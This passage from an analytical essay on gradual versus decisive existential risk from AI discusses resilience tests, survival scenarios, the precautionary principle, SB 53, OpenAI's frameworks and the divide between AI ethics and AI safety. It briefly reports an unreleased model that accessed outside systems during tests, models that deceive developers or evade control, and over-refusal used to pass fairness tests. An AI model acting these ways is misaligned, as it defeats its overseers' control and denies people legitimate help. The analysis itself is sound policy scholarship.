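blackouts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hundreds of towns could provide that many within a few years. Since towns that adopt AI early may also be richer, researchers should compare how recovery times change in each town as well as how long they are.

| Question | Evidence for the hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do places that rely on AI recover more slowly from similar shocks? | The gap widens as they rely on it more | They recover as fast as other places, or faster |
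| Do failures spread further? | One fault stops organizations in more and more sectors | Most faults stay local even as use grows |
| Do harms make one another worse? | Places with heavy job losses also lose trust and fix security flaws more slowly | The harms rise and fall separately, or dealing with one reduces the others |
| Can people undo their dependence? | Organizations that give up AI do worse than before they adopted it, and stay that way | They regain their old performance within months |

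Positive results would show lost resilience but not the existence of a threshold. To test for a threshold, researchers could adapt the five criteria that O'Brien and colleagues use to identify critical transitions in lakes: the change is abrupt, reinforcing feedback drives it, its cause builds up gradually, the system has at least two distinct states, and the system shows hysteresis. O'Brien and colleagues classified only four of the changes they examined in nine lakes as critical transitions, so other kinds of abrupt change may be common in societies too.

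Researchers could look for all five in a system much smaller than a civilization, such as a regional hospital network. Suppose a network coped with ten years of declining staff skills, then failed after a routine outage and couldn't recover when it rehired trained doctors. That would be much better evidence than a network that failed the day after its AI supplier went bankrupt, which wouldn't qualify because the cause was as sudden as the failure.

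Supporters and critics should make their predictions in advance. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, so a supporter could otherwise dismiss several good years as a temporary recovery. The predictions should also concern something the two sides disagree about. Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 5% chance of collapse by 2036 and a critic thinks there is a 0.1% chance. The absence of a collapse would barely favor the critic, because the supporter gave it a 95% chance and the critic 99.9%. But if the supporter had given an 80% chance to a widening gap in recovery times and the critic only 20%, finding no such gap would favor the critic by four to one.

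## What each pathway implies for policy and research priorities

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone has ten years of data on whether it makes societies fragile. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control, similar to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

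She would join the two in a tiered framework that builds on existing regulators, with distributed monitoring across society and central oversight of the most advanced AI. She would join them because of what she calls the risk fragmentation problem. Different groups assess social, catastrophic and existential risks with different methods, so nobody may notice a danger that builds up between their areas.

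The proposal is clearer about who should monitor risks than about who should act on them. Financial regulators can make a weak bank hold more capital, but Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what a health regulator could do if it found hospitals losing essential skills. Distributed monitoring also needs a central body to add up the demands on courts, budgets and legislators. In the earlier example, cyberattacks, job losses and misinformation together cause damage faster than it can be repaired. Three separate regulators would each report a manageable problem, and without that central body no one would see that the total was too high.

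### Reducing hazards and reducing vulnerabilities

In terms of the hazard, vulnerability and exposure scheme, central control mostly reduces the hazard. Measures of this kind include:

- testing models for dangerous abilities before release
- restricting access to the most dangerous abilities
- protecting trained models from theft
- research on making AI do what people want
- limiting or pausing the training of more capable models

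For example, in September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. It was the company's first model at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Distributed monitoring doesn't reduce anything by itself, but it can show where societies are becoming more vulnerable. They could then respond by:

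- fixing software flaws
- keeping staff who can do essential work without AI
- buying AI from several unrelated suppliers
- storing spare parts and medicines
- helping people who lose their jobs

Software companies' response to the 2026 surge in known flaws is a current example. Each fix that a hospital or power company installs removes one way for attackers, human or AI, to get in.

As that example suggests, the two kinds of measure don't correspond exactly to the two pathways. Well-defended networks would also make a takeover harder, at least for an AI that couldn't defeat every defense. And a rule against manipulative recommender systems reduces a hazard, though the harm it prevents belongs to the accumulative pathway.

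### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI rather than how AI might destroy it. They begin with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four stories in which one of the premises is false, and argue that each calls for a different strategy.

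| Story | Why humanity survives | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Work on less dramatic harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Improve alignment methods, and treat AI systems well so that they have less reason for conflict |
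| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Build better tools for doing so |

Each of the four stories is a way humanity could survive, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of destruction. With 10% for each story, the result is about 66%, and with 90% it is 0.01%. Because the result varies so much with these estimates, the method is better for finding out where two people disagree than for producing a forecast.

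Vredenburgh argues that the model treats a technical plateau as safer than it is. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, nobody would build a superintelligence, but companies and governments could keep installing today's AI for decades. Accumulative risk comes from how widely institutions use AI and how closely those uses are connected, so limits on capability don't remove it.

In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say their model already allows for this because it looks thousands of years ahead. They argue that if fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over several centuries, those systems were powerful enough to do so, and by definition there was no technical plateau. They add that the speed of a risk is separate from the kind of outcome, since AI systems could gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once.

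The reply keeps the model consistent, but it makes a technical plateau much less likely and much harder to recognize, because AI now has to remain too weak to destroy humanity even slowly. If someone lowered their estimate for the plateau story from 50% to 30% and left the other three at 50%, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 8.75%. The recommended strategy would also change, because misinformation and lost skills could be part of what destroys humanity, rather than lesser problems that remain once it is safe.

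### Waiting for an accident

A worldwide ban on dangerous AI research would be hard to achieve, since every country and company stands to benefit from advanced AI. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to such a ban. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors. But they note that cars kill more than a million people a year and no government has banned them for it.

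They illustrate the idea with a scenario in which safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, though they don't conclude that people should let cities be destroyed. They also think safety advocates should put more effort into using accidents to win bans, which they call accident leveraging. People who favor this strategy may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents afterward over laws that require a license before release, which is close to the opposite of the central control that Kasirzadeh recommends.

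Vredenburgh thinks accidents are less likely to prompt action in time when the risk is accumulative. A connected system, like the banks before a financial crisis, may absorb shocks well until it is close to its threshold, so the first accident large enough to alarm governments may be the collapse itself.

She therefore puts more weight on monitoring and on stress tests like those central banks use. A health ministry could run one in which all the hospitals in a region lose the same AI system on the same day. Testing one hospital at a time would be misleading, because that hospital could borrow doctors from its neighbors. The test would also need consequences, such as a duty to train more staff, or it would only record the decline.

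Some slow harms might cause alarm without a test. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two other critics of "AI Survival Stories", suggest that unrest over rapid automation could create political support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery and labor unrest has usually delayed automation rather than ended it. They mention one exception, a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Unrest in the United States would also have little effect on Chinese policy, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy relies on it more.

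Unemployment is still one of the more visible slow harms. Voters notice when they lose their jobs, but few would notice that young doctors had stopped learning to diagnose without AI. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore probably strongest for lost skills and hidden dependence on AI.

An incident far short of a disaster can slow AI development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. But the pause was temporary and involved only one company, and the incident was a model exceeding its limits, which is a warning sign for the decisive pathway.

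The strategy also raises a moral problem. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope that an accident will make a ban possible. The regulator would be using the victims as a means to protect everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to Sterri and Skjelbred, say they support using accidents that happen anyway, not causing or allowing them. That avoids the moral objection, but it leaves humanity relying on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to persuade the world without ending it.

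### Precaution, one decision at a time

Governments could apply the precautionary principle instead of waiting for an accident. Roughly, under this principle, decision-makers should not choose a policy that has a high enough chance of very serious harm, even if it also has great benefits. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would lead to a ban on dangerous AI. Her argument draws on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022), which examines risks that build up over many decisions.

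Suppose that each new use of AI adds a one in 100,000 chance of existential catastrophe, and that the principle forbids anything with a chance above 1%. A hospital wants to install a diagnostic system that will save lives. The risk is a thousandth of the limit, so the principle allows the system, and it allows the next one for the same reason. But 2,000 such systems together carry a risk of

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%,

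which is twice the limit. The principle permits every system on its own and forbids the whole set, and nothing in it determines which way to count. The limit is probably vague too, so even an official who knows the total is close to it can argue that one more system makes no difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrow view, judging by their record on climate change.

Thoma also warns that people may fail to follow the principle if they ignore risks they have already taken. Ignoring them is sometimes reasonable, since a dangerous experiment that ended safely last year can no longer go wrong. On the accumulative pathway, however, damage from earlier years remains. A hospital that lost its experienced doctors last year is more fragile this year, so an official who ignores that loss will underestimate the danger.

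Cappelen and colleagues agree that the problem is serious in practice, and add that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. But they think an ideal decision-maker could solve it by counting how today's choices affect later ones. Suppose this year's new uses of AI add only 0.01 percentage points of risk directly, but also make it 20 percentage points more likely that society will later take on another full point. The total added risk is then 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.21 points, or 21 times the direct risk. They also argue that if the risk keeps rising, it must eventually pass the limit, and the principle would then require a ban even if nobody could identify the exact moment.

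The advice to count later effects is useful because it gives this year's legislators a larger estimate of harm to consider. The claim about the limit helps them much less, because they need to know when a ban would be due and it shows only that one would be due eventually.

Regulators could partly avoid the problem by setting rules for the condition of society instead of judging each new use of AI. Banks must hold enough capital at all times, so a bank regulator doesn't have to work out whether one more loan would cause a financial crisis. A health ministry could similarly require each region to keep a minimum number of doctors who can diagnose without AI. The 2,000th system would then face the same rule as the first. This approach works best for things people can count, such as doctors, generators or suppliers, and it would be much harder to set a minimum for public trust.

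### Laws that look for a single incident

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risks from "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things:

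- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of a catastrophe has a low threshold, since fifty deaths are very few compared with an existential catastrophe, but it is narrow about how the harm happens. If AI errors killed five people in each of 10,000 separate incidents, 50,000 people would die without a single catastrophe under SB 53. The definition also excludes harm from smaller models and the lawful activity of the federal government, including any lawful surveillance.

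The law should still produce useful warnings about the decisive pathway. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test for that behavior, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. From 2027 the state must summarize these reports each year. It must also review each year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers need updating, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

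A law that covers only single incidents is much easier to enforce, because an incident has a date, a cause and usually a responsible company. Many slow harms may also belong under privacy, employment or consumer law instead. But a single-incident law can't address the combined effect of harms that are each too small or too gradual to count.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to comply with SB 53, uses the same thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion from a single incident. It treats these as examples of severe harm, so other harms could qualify. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, which could easily contribute to an accumulative catastrophe. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not set risk tiers for it, as it has for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.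 The company thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand, which seems right for a harm that depends on how millions of people use a model.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a dangerous ability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can therefore meet the last criterion if nobody could undo it. The measurability requirement is a bigger obstacle for the accumulative pathway, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure a society's fragility. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so these criteria may change.

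Even a perfect company framework would miss much of the accumulative risk. OpenAI can restrict its own models, but it can't control how many other companies' systems a hospital uses, or whether the hospital still trains doctors. Only a government or a sector-wide regulator could control those things.

### Measures that reduce one danger and increase another

Some policies against one pathway could make the other more likely.

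| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Letting only a few licensed companies build advanced AI | A careless developer builds something uncontrollable | A few people gain lasting power, and everyone depends on the same models |
| Monitoring how people use AI | Someone secretly designs a pathogen | People censor themselves and trust their government less |
| Encouraging many competing suppliers | One fault stops many organizations at once | More companies race to build powerful AI |
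| Restricting models that find software flaws | Attackers use them to break into networks | Defenders fix flaws more slowly |

The harms in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario include mass surveillance and the concentration of AI in a few companies. She doesn't explain how central control of advanced AI would avoid making them worse. The danger could be greater than a gradual loss of trust, because a would-be dictator would have a strong reason to seize an agency that decides who may use advanced AI.

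The severity of the conflict depends on what the authorities need to monitor. Training the most capable models takes large data centers, and inspectors can count the chips in a building without reading anyone's messages. Preventing one person from designing a pathogen with a small model at home might require much more intrusive monitoring. A government could reduce the conflict by focusing its monitoring on data centers and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, and by giving courts and journalists the means to check what inspectors do.

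Other measures, such as backup power, faster security fixes and practice at working without AI, help against both pathways and have little downside. They would also be useful in a crisis caused by a criminal or a storm.

### How likely each pathway is

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort these into one pathway in which no one intends to kill and four in which a state, another institution, an individual or an AI does. They point out that humanity must prevent all five to survive, which they acknowledge is true by definition. This is a reason not to ignore any pathway, but it can't show how to divide a limited budget, because spending usually reduces the chance of a catastrophe without eliminating it.

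Dividing a budget between the two pathways requires at least rough probabilities, and Kasirzadeh gives none. She wants research on how social risks compound to receive as much attention as research on the failure of superintelligent AI. The work on social risks would include formal maps of how the harms interact and methods for estimating the chance that they combine. Cappelen and colleagues leave aside how likely gradual economic disempowerment is compared with a deadly virus or military weapons. Their figures therefore cover every route together, and the surveys they mention in support concern the risk of extinction from AI as a whole.

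Tom Davidson comes closer to a comparison. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But his guess is informal, and it covers a slow loss of control rather than a collapse like the one in the 2040 scenario.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose that a government can afford one of two programs that cost the same, and that the risk of existential catastrophe is 5% through the decisive pathway and 2% through the accumulative one. Technical safety research would cut the decisive risk by a tenth, saving 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 percentage points. A resilience program would cut the accumulative risk by a fifth. It would also cut the decisive risk by a twentieth, because stronger defenses make a takeover harder. In total it would save

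0.2 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.65 points,

so resilience is the better choice. All these numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them reverse the result.

| Change to the assumptions | Saved by technical research | Saved by resilience | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 | Resilience |
| The accumulative risk is 1% | 0.50 | 0.45 | Technical research |
| The decisive risk is 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Technical research |
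| Resilience doesn't reduce the decisive risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | Technical research |
| Technical research also cuts the accumulative risk by a tenth | 0.70 | 0.65 | Technical research |
| Technical research leads to controls that raise the accumulative risk by a tenth | 0.30 | 0.65 | Resilience |

A formula shows where the answer changes. Let d be the decisive risk and a the accumulative risk. Technical research removes a share t of the decisive risk, while resilience removes a share r of the accumulative risk and a share s of the decisive one. Resilience is better when

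a/d > (t − s)/r.

With the original shares, the right-hand side is (0.1 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.25. The accumulative risk therefore has to be more than a quarter of the decisive risk, or above 1.25% if the decisive risk is 5%. Someone who thinks humanity would almost certainly rebuild after a collapse may put the accumulative risk far below that threshold.

Timing can also change which work should take priority. If most of the decisive risk comes in the next five years, a resilience program that takes ten years to have any effect will do little to prevent a takeover. More technical research will also do little if people already know how to make AI safe but companies don't use the methods.

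A government may also do better by funding both programs in part. The first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. If half the money for either program produced 60% of its benefit, spending half on each would save 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.69 points, more than either program would save with all the money. This supports Kasirzadeh's call to study both pathways, though the best split is unlikely to be exactly equal.

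The choice between funding resilience and funding technical research depends as much on s, the effect of resilience on takeover risk, as on the probability of the accumulative pathway. If better defenses cut the decisive risk by a tenth instead of a twentieth, resilience would match technical research even if the accumulative risk were zero. Against an AI that could defeat any defense, s would be close to zero. For weaker systems, researchers can begin to estimate s by measuring how much longer AI agents take to break into well-defended networks and how often they fail. Those estimates would help governments choose even if the dispute over accumulative collapse remained unresolved.

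## Whether the accumulative view can join AI ethics and AI safety

The choice between funding resilience and funding technical research resembles an older disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance, while safety researchers mostly study how to keep advanced AI under control, and many of them worry about human extinction. Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative hypothesis can bring the two groups together, because it implies that some of the harms ethicists study could cause the catastrophe that safety researchers fear.

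### Two research communities

In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI. Kasirzadeh cites a CNN interview in which he said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out when Google ousted Gebru in 2020. So the two sides also disagree about past conduct, and no theory of risk can settle that disagreement.

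Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the divide, one of which is technical. Discussions of existential risk developed around reinforcement learning, which trains an AI agent by rewarding what it does, so people asked what would happen if the agent pursued the wrong goal. Ethicists study a wider range of systems, including ones with no goals of their own, such as a program that scores loan applicants.

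The other reason is moral. Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky are often associated with effective altruism, the effort to do as much good as possible with limited resources, or with longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Some ethicists find these outlooks objectionable or irrelevant.

The technical reason for separating the two fields is probably weaker than it used to be, since researchers in both now study the same language models. But they still explain failures differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethicists blame social systems that reproduce old inequalities on a larger scale. If a hiring program rejects too many women, a safety researcher might ask whether its objective matched what the employer wanted. An ethicist might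 ask who chose the objective and whose past decisions the program learned from, and one audit could easily cover both sets of questions.

### How often they work together

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI ethics and AI safety by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. Only 609 of these, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

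Some of these within-field collaborations would happen by chance. Based on the figures for each field, safety authors fill about 55% of the places in these collaborations and ethics authors about 45%. If they had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of their collaborations (0.55² + 0.45²) would still have been within a single field.

However, Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as covering authors who work exclusively in one field. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. This share probably overstates how many people work on both subjects, because a few shared terms are enough to count, but the divide still looks less severe with these authors included.

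Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two. But when they assigned authors to fields at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the fragility seems to arise because any such network depends on a few prolific people. The distance between authors is better evidence that the fields are separate. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random assignment.

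The study leaves out journals and preprints, and co-authorship can't show whether people read one another's work. Two groups can also write few papers together without being at odds, as heart surgeons and cancer specialists presumably do.

### What the unification argument needs

Kasirzadeh calls the separation between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound". Her argument can be put in four steps:

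1. Some of AI's social harms compound, meaning that they add up and make one another worse.
2. Compounding harms can weaken societies until some event causes an unrecoverable collapse.
3. An unrecoverable collapse is an existential catastrophe.
4. Therefore some social risks are also existential risks, and the two are not separate categories.

The second step is the doubtful one, mainly because survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild. But a single set of social harms that could end in permanent collapse would be enough to refute a strict separation between AI ethics and AI safety. It would not show that any other social harm matters for humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh accepts this limit and says in a footnote that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications.

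She therefore limits the accumulative pathway to "critically significant" social risks. This phrase determines which risks count, but she omits it from her formal definition and leaves better ways of identifying such disruptions to later research. If it only means "able to contribute to an existential catastrophe", it doesn't help decide which harms qualify. A useful criterion would be one people could check beforehand, such as whether a harm damages the institutions that repair other harms. Widespread AI propaganda might meet that criterion, while a face-recognition error that jails one innocent person, though a serious injustice, probably wouldn't.

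The two fields can also be connected without the accumulative hypothesis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described their 2022 paper as a bridge between AI ethics and AI safety, though it treats present harms only as existential risk factors.

### The distraction argument

Many ethicists think talk of extinction does harm. Roytburg and Miller describe these ethicists' fear as one of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative future danger. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

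Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether the discussion causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

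Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, according to a 2024 report they cite. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, and it could have caused the increase in worry as well. Executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but that is common in large industries, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down risks. AI companies also still respond to present problems. In 2024, for example, Google withdrew an image generator that was producing historically inaccurate pictures.

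Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California enacted a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, the following year, which weakens the example. But one such law doesn't show that legislators have lost interest in present harms.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest might have grown more without such talk. For example, funding for research on bias could rise from $10 million to $15 million when it would otherwise have reached $20 million.

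### Experiments with headlines

Experiments can deal with this problem by comparing people who have read about existential risk with similar people who haven't. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments, conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 participants from the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 from the United States.

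Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

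The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
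| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upward because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would have looked significant by luck.

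If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in Study 2, where participants who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have less impact, but the p-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect didn't appear in Study 3, which was larger but had no British participants. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

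This is good evidence against the simplest distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. It is much less informative about institutions, because a foundation has to divide a fixed budget between the two dangers, while a participant can rate both highly. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how existential narratives affect political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

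### Harms that matter for their own sake

An ethicist could accept that existential risk doesn't distract people and still object to Kasirzadeh's way of joining the fields. If software wrongly cuts off benefits to 5,000 disabled people, they have been wronged whether or not the error makes a collapse more likely, and it seems perverse to ask them to show that it does. If funders used the accumulative hypothesis to decide what to fund, they might be especially likely to neglect harms to small or powerless groups, because those groups can suffer a great deal without destabilizing anyone else.

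*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) gives existential risk as a reason to study an ordinary harm. It cites Kasirzadeh in reply to the view that safety research should cover only catastrophic risks, arguing that declining prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could fuel polarization and eventually lead to catastrophe. This argument may persuade a safety researcher, but unemployment would still be worth studying if the predicted chain of effects turned out to be wrong.

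Kasirzadeh's other work suggests that she would agree. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that equating AI safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the existential predictions against safety measures in general. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* also calls for sustained attention to accumulating harms, without relying on a link to existential risk.

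These replies work if the existential link is only an extra reason to care about a harm, but they would be less reassuring in practice if that link were the reason for most of the funding.

### Whether the concept becomes too broad

Safety researchers might have the opposite worry, that "existential risk" will lose its meaning if it covers propaganda and unemployment. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term primarily for the risk of extinction, since that is what most of the AI debate is about. On that definition, the third step of Kasirzadeh's argument fails whenever a collapse leaves survivors. Extinction after a collapse seems unlikely, so the argument would rarely hold.

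But the narrower definition would also exclude a future in which people survive under permanent AI control, which is one of the main things safety researchers are trying to prevent. Carlsmith's argument, for example, ends in permanent disempowerment and doesn't require extinction. Kasirzadeh's use of the term also has precedent, because Bostrom and Ord had long counted unrecoverable collapse as existential.

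The worry about attention is harder to answer. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't intend to diminish the importance of engaging with existential risk, and they expect a broader field to attract more funding. But giving compounding social risks equal attention, as Kasirzadeh proposes, could still take money from research on superintelligence. Suppose a $100 million fund spends $90 million on controlling superintelligence. Splitting the fund equally would cut that work by $40 million, and the fund would have to grow to $180 million for an equal split to restore the original $90 million.

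Some safety writers have adopted the concept anyway. Grey and Segerie include five accumulative risks in their survey: damage to shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, lock-in of today's values, and growing dependence on AI. The survey also has long sections on misuse and misalignment, so at least a textbook can cover both kinds of risk.

### Cooperation without a shared theory

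Other proposals for joining the fields don't depend on accumulating harms leading to catastrophe. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already called the apparent disconnect between the two sets of concerns a mistake. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who can't settle a deep disagreement agree on a policy and leave their reasons aside. States did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

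Stix and Maas suggest four areas where AI ethics and AI safety could work together: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on systems that secretly shape what people see and believe. One person might vote for a law setting such limits because they object to companies exploiting personal data, and another because they fear the technology could preserve one generation's values forever.

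Stix and Maas use three cases from earlier technologies to show what is at stake. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers argued publicly over what their field could do, and Stix and Maas think they lost a chance to involve politicians in responsible development as a result. Scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. The third case is a conference on genetic engineering. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the missile treaty also depended on two governments wanting it.

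Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. They may break down when AI changes, or cut short a debate that people could have resolved. They may also produce only vague principles, such as "AI developers should be responsible", which nobody can enforce. And they don't help where the two groups want different things, such as when one grant could pay for either an audit of racial bias or research on deceptive AI.

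Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead treat AI safety as a branch of ordinary engineering safety, like the safety of aircraft or medicines. They reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Only some of the papers discussed existential risk directly. This shows that safety research is broader than its reputation, but it is less useful for settling the dispute with ethicists. The search looked for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so it was bound to find a lot of engineering research. It also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

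Ordinary risk management offers a similar compromise. A chemical company can prevent small leaks this year and also plan for its main product becoming illegal, without deciding which problem is the "real" one. It can also tolerate a remote danger for now while keeping it under review. But applying this approach to AI requires both ethics and safety researchers to accept rough estimates of likelihood and severity, and some ethicists regard the choice of which risks to estimate as the political question in dispute.

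The concerns of AI ethics and AI safety may overlap more in regulation than one would expect from the argument between the two fields. According to an article in Lawfare, serious harms of either kind require oversight at every major stage, from design and training to changes after release. A regulator that can inspect a model for bias already has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to inspect one for dangerous capabilities.

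AI ethics and AI safety can also share research methods. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to look for the causes of bias. Kasirzadeh also mentions interpretability, as a method that began with work on social risks and is now used in research on existential ones. Roytburg and Miller also propose tests in which a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. A model could then no longer pass by refusing nearly everything that members of one group ask.
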